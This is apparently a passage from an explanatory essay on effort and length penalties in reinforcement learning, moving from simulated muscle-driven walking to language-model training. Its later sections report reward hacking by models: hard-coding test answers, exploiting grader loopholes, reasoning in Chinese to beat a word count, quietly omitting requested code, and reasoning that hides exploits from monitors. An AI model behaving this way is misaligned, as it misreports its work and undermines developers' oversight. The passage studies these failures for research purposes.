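The rule resembles the changing multiplier that Bohez and colleagues used for a robot. The effort weight rose quickly to a high value for simple bodies, but complex bodies went through repeated collapses before the increases became slow enough to prevent them.

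The table compares the results with a reflex controller, a hand-designed set of rules that turn muscle stretch and force into muscle signals. The match is the share of the stride in which the average joint angles lie within one standard deviation of human data. The ground in the last column was made of ten one-metre tiles with slopes of up to 5 degrees, and the policies had trained only on flat ground.

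| Controller and body | Muscles | Match with human walking | Distance on uneven ground (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexes, planar body | 18 | 68% | 2.5 |
| Learned, planar body | 18 | 67% | 10.4 |
| Learned, simple 3D body | 22 | 73% | 5.6 |
| Learned, detailed 3D body (H2190) | 90 | 50% | 10.6 |
| Learned, detailed 3D body (MyoLeg) | 80 | 43% | Not tested |

On the planar body, the learned policy matched people about as well as the reflexes did and handled slopes far better. These results come from the most human-like policy from ten training runs, so a typical run would do worse. Human data also guided the choice of weights, though all four bodies used the same weights.

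Schumacher and colleagues then removed parts of the reward. Every reduced version matched people less well and used more muscle activity, and rewarding only speed produced the least human-like gait. That version lacked both the effort and the pain terms, so it doesn't show how much the pain term alone contributes.

They also tried replacing the effort term with metabolic energy or cost of transport. Muscle activity was sometimes low, but the movement was further from human data. They suspect that saving energy is "not enough of an incentive for human-like gait" when a policy is as flexible as theirs. The comparison may have favoured their own reward, because they had tuned its weights for human likeness, but the result is consistent with Ackermann and van den Bogert's.

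Newer work still adds other terms to the energy cost. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control*, Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026) aim to reduce the metabolic energy used by a simulated person wearing a powered hip device, and their reward for the person includes three extra terms to regularize the gait.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) makes low effort the goal and treats speed, foot force, joint torque and muscle use as limits. The reward at each step is 1 minus the effort. Whenever the body breaks a limit, the method multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by a factor below 1. If the factor is 0.9 at every step, a reward ten steps ahead is multiplied by 0.9 eleven times and keeps about 31% of its value. The 1 in the reward therefore acts as a survival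 bonus that shrinks when the body breaks a limit.

On the 90-muscle body, this approach produced a walk as human-like as the best from Schumacher and colleagues' method, and it trained more steadily. Its most human-like policy appeared after 21 million simulation steps, compared with 90 million for theirs. Minimising effort can evidently be the main goal of a learned walk, if the limits rule out alternatives to walking that take less effort.

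### Changing the body or the controller

Ackermann and van den Bogert varied the cost on a fixed body, but changing the body can matter just as much. In Schumacher and colleagues' experiments, the two detailed bodies had similar numbers of muscles and joints and the same reward, but H2190 walked more naturally. MyoLeg swayed from side to side, and its foot force lacked the two peaks of human walking. H2190 has elastic tendons, while MyoLeg's are rigid, which may explain part of the difference. But the bodies also differ in muscle layout, foot shape and simulator, so the comparison can't show which feature was responsible.

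In four-legged models, even the distribution of weight can change the cheapest gait. An analysis that Polet and Bertram cite uses the ratio

4I / (m l²)

where I is the trunk's resistance to pitching, m is the body's mass and l is the distance from shoulder to hip. The ratio is 1 if half the mass sits at the shoulders and half at the hips. Below about 1, trotting is the cheapest way to run. Above it, the tölt is cheaper, a four-beat running gait known from Icelandic horses. Dogs have a ratio of about 0.84. A robot with heavy equipment at both ends of its trunk could therefore have a different cheapest gait from a dog's, under exactly the same energy cost.

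Lee and colleagues instead kept the body and the reward fixed and varied the controller. Each controller had to make the 90-muscle H2190 body sprint. The reward rose exponentially with forward speed and fell if the body drifted sideways. It did not penalise effort, pain or asymmetry. An episode ended if the body dropped too low.

In the usual set-up, the policy sends a signal directly to each muscle. In theirs, it sets a threshold length λ for each muscle, and a fixed rule modelled on the stretch reflex does the rest:

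signal = 50 × (length − λ) + 0.1 × stretching speed

The rule keeps the signal between 0 and 1, and the speed term counts only while the muscle is lengthening. Lengths are fractions of the muscle's ideal length. A muscle that is 0.01 beyond its threshold and not moving gets a signal of 0.5, and one that is 0.02 beyond gets the full signal. The policy changes the thresholds only about eight times per stride, whenever a foot lands or leaves the ground and usually once between one such event and the next. Because muscles that lengthen together also contract together, random changes to the thresholds produce coordinated movements.

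Under direct muscle control, the body took a step or two, kicked backward and dived to the ground. The exploration method that Schumacher and colleagues had built on reached about 2.6 m/s in a lopsided fast walk with the trunk leaning far forward. The reflex-based controller learned an upright, symmetrical sprint at up to 4.7 m/s. Holding direct muscle signals steady between the same moments helped much less, so most of the improvement came from the reflex rule.

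By the test used earlier for strange gaits, these failures happened because the search did not find the higher-scoring gait. At full speed the sprint earns about 110 per step, while the lopsided walk earns about 13 under the same reward. The human-like gait already scored higher without an energy cost, so the fix required only a controller that could find it.

The model's sprint differed from a human's. People bend the knee further as they run faster, to 117 degrees at 4.5 m/s, but the model's knee bend stayed near its slow-running value of 85 degrees. Its muscle timing matched recordings well for the calf but poorly for the shin. The simulated muscles lose force as they shorten faster, which partly limited the model's top speed. When Lee and colleagues relaxed this limit, the top speed rose to about 6.5 m/s.

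Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion*, build more of the gait into the controller. A complete set of walking reflexes drives an 18-muscle planar body, and the policy can adjust only four reflex settings, each by up to half its normal value. They report that the joints moved more like a human's and the walk was more symmetrical, and that the body kept walking without retraining when they weakened its muscles or disturbed it. Much of the natural look of the gait was present before learning began, since the reflexes alone could already make the body walk.

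Lee and colleagues' reflex rule contains no walking pattern, so their sprint is the stronger evidence that a natural gait can appear without an effort cost. But effort should matter least in sprinting, because a sprinter needs nearly all of their strength to go faster, while someone walking at 1.2 m/s has strength to spare and can waste it in many ways. Lee and colleagues chose sprinting partly because its goal is uncontroversial, and they have not yet tested the controller on walking.

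## Effort penalties outside locomotion

Rewards can penalize kinds of effort other than energy use. Developers of language models often penalize long outputs, because longer text takes more computing time. As with robots, the penalty might steer training toward the behaviour the designer wanted, or only toward whatever behaviour scores well with the least effort.

### When a penalty favours the intended behaviour

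Suppose a behaviour earns a reward R and takes effort E, and the penalty weight is λ. The intended behaviour beats an exploit, meaning a behaviour that scores well without doing what the designer wanted, only if

R_intended − λE_intended > R_exploit − λE_exploit

or, rearranged,

λ(E_exploit − E_intended) > R_exploit − R_intended

A designer needs help when the exploit earns at least as much as the intended behaviour, which makes the right side zero or more. The left side can then be larger only if the exploit takes more effort. The table gives R − λE for a strange gait and for a program that prints hard-coded test answers instead of computing them.

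| Behaviour | R | E | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flailing gait | 10 | 8 | 10 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| Natural gait | 9 | 3 | 9 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 6 |
| Hard-coded answers | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9 |
| Honest program | 10 | 6 | 10 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 4 |

The flailing gait takes 5 more units of effort than the natural gait to earn 1 more unit of reward, so the natural gait scores higher once the penalty weight λ exceeds 0.2. Above a λ of 3, standing still scores higher than both gaits. The two programs score the same when λ is zero, and the hard-coded program's lead grows as λ increases.

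Better tests change the reward R instead of penalizing effort. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a manual check of 700 programs from a model trained on competitive programming. The check found hacks in 60 of them, usually hard-coded sample answers, and 59 of those 60 failed every hidden test. If hidden tests cut the reward for hard-coding from 10 to 2, the honest program wins without an effort penalty and keeps winning until λ reaches 1.6. A heavier penalty makes hard-coding win again.

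### Little reasoning as a sign of cheating

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that a model cheats when cheating is easier than solving the problem. If so, a cheating model should be able to answer long before it finishes writing its reasoning.

The researchers trained models of several sizes on problems with deliberate loopholes. In one maths version, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. One coding version put a solution in the prompt, and another accepted any program that contained the word "else". To identify cheating in the first maths version, the researchers replaced the disguised answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model failed.

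Their detector, TRACE, works as follows:

1. Cut the model's reasoning off at several points along its length.
2. At each point, force the model to answer at once. For maths, sample five answers and average their rewards.
3. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning completed, and take the area under the curve as the score.
4. Flag the answer if its score is higher than the model's average before training.

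If a model can earn the full reward only after 80% of its reasoning, the score is 0.2. If it can do so after 10%, the score is 0.9, which suggests that most of the reasoning was for show.

Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with monitors, larger language models that checked the reasoning for cheating. They scored both with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cheating a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. In one test on a model with 3 billion parameters, TRACE reached nearly 1.0 in maths, while the monitor levelled off at about 0.7. In coding, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. TRACE also scored above 0.8 in maths when only a quarter or a half of the training problems had a loophole.

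These results support the worry about hard-coded tests, since the exploits took less reasoning than genuine solutions. But the results come from small models and artificial loopholes. TRACE can also flag overthinking as cheating, because a model that keeps writing after it has found the answer also gets a high score.

Reasoning length was not a useful sign of cheating because it changed in much the same way during training whether or not the model cheated. A cheating model could still write a long, plausible solution, although one small model skipped the reasoning entirely when it learned the "else" trick. A length penalty therefore depends on how much a model writes, which may have little to do with how much reasoning it needed.

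When Wang and colleagues replaced a disguised answer such as 12 with an expression such as 3×3+3, the model took longer to learn to exploit the hint, and longer still when the expression had more steps. It eventually earned nearly the full reward in every version. These runs had no effort penalty, so they don't show whether one would have stopped the model from using the harder hints. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also found less cheating on a harder set of coding problems, which it attributes to cheating being harder there.

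To discourage this kind of cheating, a designer would have to penalize too little effort rather than too much. Wang and colleagues considered penalizing high TRACE scores during training, but they expect models would learn to cheat in ways that show only when the reasoning is complete. Rewarding longer reasoning has a similar weakness. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models exploited rewards meant to encourage longer answers and more complex reasoning.

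### Exploits that take more words

Some exploits in language models resemble the flailing gait. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in a video. The scoring method ignored synonyms and did not penalize extra guesses, so the model listed many emotion words to raise its chance of a match. The developers multiplied the reward by a factor that falls as the list grows longer than the correct one. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model's answers grew rapidly while its reasoning stayed about the same length, apparently because the reward favoured long answers. With a length penalty, the answers stayed shorter and the reasoning grew along with them.

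In both cases the exploit consisted of adding words, so the length penalty discouraged it directly. In other tasks, a model can exploit the reward by writing less. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) rewarded a model only for giving the correct final label. Its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had no real content. A length penalty would have pushed the model to shorten them further.

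### What length penalties do to accuracy

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual formula for a length penalty in a reasoning model:

reward = 1 − γ × length if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

Length is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Under this formula, a model gains nothing by shortening a wrong answer, but the weight γ still has to suit the problem. With γ at 0.0001, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens earns 0.6, while one of 12,000 tokens earns −0.2, less than a wrong answer. *Think Dense, Not Long* observes that simply adding a length penalty often lowers performance, and names a mismatch between the penalty and the problem's difficulty as one of two causes.

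Without such a condition, the penalty can teach a model to stop early instead of solving the problem, much as a heavy energy cost can teach a robot to stand still. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of this risk when every step is penalized.

Results vary even among well-designed penalties. *ExpThink* (2026) adjusts the penalty to the difficulty of each problem. It cut the average number of reasoning steps from 218.3 to 80.6, while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. Words that signal hesitation or a change of mind, such as "wait" and "but", became 79% less common. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), by contrast, a penalty that applied only above 8,000 tokens cut average reasoning length from 10,481 to 4,012 tokens, about half that threshold, and lowered the score from 24.60 to 20.91.

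These results are compatible if there is a best length. In *When More Is Less*, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy typically rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and they attribute the fall to errors that accumulate over many steps. A length penalty would then help a model that writes too much and harm one that already writes about the right amount. Average accuracy can also hide changes in both directions. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) found that shortening a model's reasoning corrected some wrong answers by removing misleading steps, but made a smaller number of right answers wrong by removing useful steps.

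### Shortcuts on other tasks

A model can keep its accuracy on the training task and still learn to cut corners elsewhere. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a write-up by Luc Feron and a co-author, tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. They trained it on maths problems with the reward

accuracy × (1 − α × relative length)

where relative length runs from 0 to 1 and compares each correct answer with the other correct answers to the same problem. With α at 0.4, every correct answer earns at least 0.6, so a long correct answer always beats a wrong one.

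The model's accuracy on a maths competition held steady, but its success rate fell from 94% to 84% when Feron and his co-author asked it to count the spelling mistakes in a long text that contained one. The original model had checked the text word by word. In half of its failures, the new model went through the text a paragraph at a time and found nothing. It went back to checking each word when they told it to work step by step, so it still had the ability but used it less readily. Each rate comes from about 100 attempts, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

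The researchers also asked a more heavily penalized version of the model to move one function out of a block of code and return the complete code. On two tasks, it often left out the functions that came after the one it moved, none of which needed changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later function did need a change, the model included it and performance recovered. They describe the omission as a minor form of laziness that preserves the essence of the task. That description seems generous, since the request was for complete, working code and there was no sign in the model's reasoning that it had left anything out.

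This is a milder fault than hard-coding test answers. The experiment shows that a length penalty can encourage shortcuts, but because it contained no deliberate loophole, it doesn't show how often the penalty would lead a model to cheat on tests that include one.

Models can also exploit the way a penalty measures length. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which MacDermott and colleagues penalized the number of words. The models learned to reason in Chinese, presumably because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, which kept the count low.

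### Whether the reasoning stays readable

Developers read a model's reasoning, or have another model read it, partly to catch cheating. A length penalty could hide exploits as well as encourage them if it removes the reasoning that would reveal them. In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and they named length penalties as one reason monitoring might become less effective. Most of their evidence compares models set to think for longer or shorter times, rather than models trained to be brief.

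Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested the training directly. They trained three models on competition maths, using three kinds of length pressure: a fixed limit, a target length stated in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other answers to the same problem. They tested the models trained on stated targets at three different lengths, which made 15 settings in all. They then measured two things:

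- **Monitorability** is whether a reader can tell from the reasoning that something improper influenced the answer, such as the user's political views or a remark that most colleagues prefer a certain diagnosis.
- **Faithfulness** is whether the reasoning helps a reader predict how the model will answer similar questions.

Reasoning mostly remained monitorable after it was shortened. Even when it was 70% shorter, it still showed when a model was adapting its answer to please the user. On medical questions, monitorability scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) usually fell by 0.1 or less, but the shortest target length lowered them by more than 0.2 on all three models. When one model gave an answer that followed a misleading remark, its reasoning did not mention the remark 40% of the time, up from 6%. The drop in monitorability depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the original model's,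 rather than on its final length.

Faithfulness fell in 11 of the 15 settings, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently, not because information was missing. Even a complete explanation of one answer was therefore less useful for predicting the next. Before training, one model predicted diabetes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no diabetes for 99% of the others. After training, it predicted diabetes for about a quarter of patients with normal glucose, though it still gave glucose as the main factor in its reasoning.

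*Side effects of length penalty in RL* found the opposite when it measured faithfulness by whether a model that followed a hint gave the hint as a reason for its answer. The more training had shortened the reasoning, the more often the model cited the hint. The two results are compatible, because a model can cite hints more often and still become less consistent from one question to the next.

Removing length penalties would not be enough to keep reasoning from becoming misleading, because this can also happen without them. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained models on faulty rewards, including one for programs that passed some tests but not all. The models exploited the rewards in 87% of cases on average, and a monitor reading their reasoning caught only 18% of the exploits. When the reward favoured answers above a stated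 word limit, the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, while the answer could be three times too long.

Brevity can help or hinder human readers. The user study in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found that long, repetitive reasoning overwhelmed people looking for errors, but abrupt jumps between steps also made the reasoning hard to follow.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

An effort penalty discourages effort regardless of its purpose. Another kind of regularizer penalizes the difference between the new policy and a trusted one. Chatbot developers commonly use this kind when they train a model on a learned estimate of what people prefer.

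Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain why penalising departures from ordinary behaviour can prevent reward hacking. A designer usually picks a reward that matches the real goal in ordinary behaviour. In ordinary traffic, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. When the researchers trained simulated self-driving cars to raise the average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps to keep highway traffic flowing freely, and cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. A penalty on energy use would probably have encouraged this, since a stopped car uses very little. But human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a penalty for departing from human driving discourages it.

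Their method maximizes

reward as written − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the written reward and the real goal under the trusted policy, and σ is the standard deviation of the written reward. With a correlation of 0.6, λ is 0.8σ, and with 0.9 it is 0.44σ, so the penalty is lighter when the written reward correlates more closely with the real goal. The χ² divergence compares how often the new and trusted policies reach each situation. If the trusted policy spends 1% of its time in one situation and 99% in another, while the new policy splits its time equally, χ² is about 24. The more common KL divergence is about 1.6, because it grows with the logarithm of the ratio.

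The table gives results on the real goal, where higher is better. The glucose task is to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and its written reward puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patients' health.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy, no further training | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Written reward only | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
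| Penalty on different actions (KL) | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Penalty on different situations and actions (χ²) | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the real goal | −0.93 | −43.4 | Not tested |

The glucose task shows that a cost penalty can itself cause harm, because the policy earned reward by saving money on insulin while patients got worse. Comparing actions did not help there, since each dose could be only slightly smaller than usual and the shortfall still added up to dangerous glucose levels. For the chatbot task, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent because a whole answer counts as one action. Laidlaw and colleagues report the best penalty weight for each method, judged by the real goal, which a designer normally can't measure so directly.

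With a KL penalty, the effect on the gaits and programs is easy to calculate. The best policy chooses each behaviour with a probability proportional to

(probability under the trusted policy) × e^(R/λ)

Suppose the trusted policy walks naturally 99% of the time and flails 1% of the time, and that the natural gait earns a reward of 9 while flailing earns 10. The natural gait remains more common as long as λ exceeds about 0.22. Staying close to the trusted policy works however much energy each gait uses, but only if that policy already walks well. An untrained policy moves at random, so staying close to it would not help. Rewarding a robot for resembling recorded animal motion is one way to supply an example of natural walking when no such policy exists.

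The two programs earn equal rewards, so the penalty keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the trusted model. If that model solves a problem honestly in 50% of attempts and hard-codes the answers in 1%, about one success in 51 will be a cheat. If it solves a harder problem honestly in 0.01% of attempts and still hard-codes the answers in 1%, about 99% of the successes will be cheats. Staying close to the trusted model is therefore least useful when that model can't do the task, which is often why a developer is training it further.

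Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty can also fail when the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose that under the trusted policy the chance of an error above t is 1/t². A new policy can seek out an error of about t with probability 10/t and otherwise behave as before. This raises the average reward by about 10 whatever the value of t, but the KL divergence falls from about 0.09 when t is 1,000 to 0.00016 when t is a million. By seeking out rarer and larger errors, the policy can keep the same gain in reward for almost no penalty, while doing no better on the real goal.

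If errors in the reward are light-tailed and unrelated to real quality, the best policies under a small enough penalty do well on the real goal. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models that appeared to be light-tailed, but they doubt that errors are unrelated to quality in practice and warn that future rewards could have heavier tails. Capping the reward prevents the failure that heavy tails cause. The reward for passing a set of tests is already capped, so a closeness penalty has trouble with hard-coding only when the trusted model does it too often.

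### Penalizing side effects

Laidlaw and colleagues mention impact regularization as another approach to reward hacking. It penalizes an agent for changing the world more than its task requires, for example by comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. A robot that knocks over a chair while crossing a room would lose reward even if the chair did not slow it down.

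A penalty for changing the surroundings would hardly affect a strange gait on an empty simulated floor, because the gait changes almost nothing except the position of the body. In a furnished room, the penalty would discourage flailing limbs that hit things. A program that prints memorized answers doesn't change its surroundings either, so the penalty would help only if the program cheated by altering the test files or the grader, and the designer had included those among the things that should not change.

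| Penalty on | Strange gait | Hard-coded tests | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Discourages it if it takes more effort than an ordinary gait | Encourages them | No penalty |
| Distance from a trusted policy | Discourages it if the trusted policy walks well | Discourages them if the trusted policy rarely cheats compared with how often it succeeds | Penalized if the trusted policy usually acts |
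| Side effects | Little effect unless it disturbs the surroundings | Little effect unless the program tampers with the tests | Usually no penalty |

### A general preference for direct behaviour

The best argument for effort penalties extends the lesson of the two-motor example, where most solutions were wasteful, to tasks in general. A designer can't list every pointless movement or every way to pad an answer, but all of them take effort, so one penalty discourages them all. It needs no trusted policy and no list of things to leave undisturbed. It also applies to exploits nobody has thought of, provided they need extra steps. A model that had to tamper with a grader, cover its tracks and still write a convincing solution would be penalized for each step. *ExpThink* achieved shorter and more accurate reasoning, which suggests that the benefit can extend beyond robots.

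The objection to effort penalties is that an agent can also save effort by doing nothing or by doing the job badly. Doing nothing is easier to prevent. If the penalty applies only to successful attempts, an agent that does nothing earns no reward. Most length penalties for reasoning models work this way. A survival bonus doesn't prevent inaction, as the standing robots showed.

Shortcuts are harder to prevent with an effort penalty, because a shortcut that fools the grader earns the same reward as a real solution. A hard-coded program that passes the tests gets full marks and a bonus for being short. In walking, the penalty offers some protection because a body has to cover the distance to earn the progress reward, and many strange ways of doing so are strenuous, although dragging the feet saves effort. In coding and reasoning, the part of the task that takes the most effort is often the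 part the grader can't check, so skipping it reduces the penalty most.

A designer can sometimes change which behaviour takes the least effort. Suppose the penalty is based on program length, a genuine solution takes 300 characters, and each hard-coded answer takes 20. With 5 tests, hard-coding every answer takes 100 characters and has the smaller penalty. The genuine solution has the smaller penalty if the designer uses 50 tests, because hard-coding then takes 1,000 characters. If the penalty is based on running time instead, looking up a stored answer may still be faster however many tests there are.
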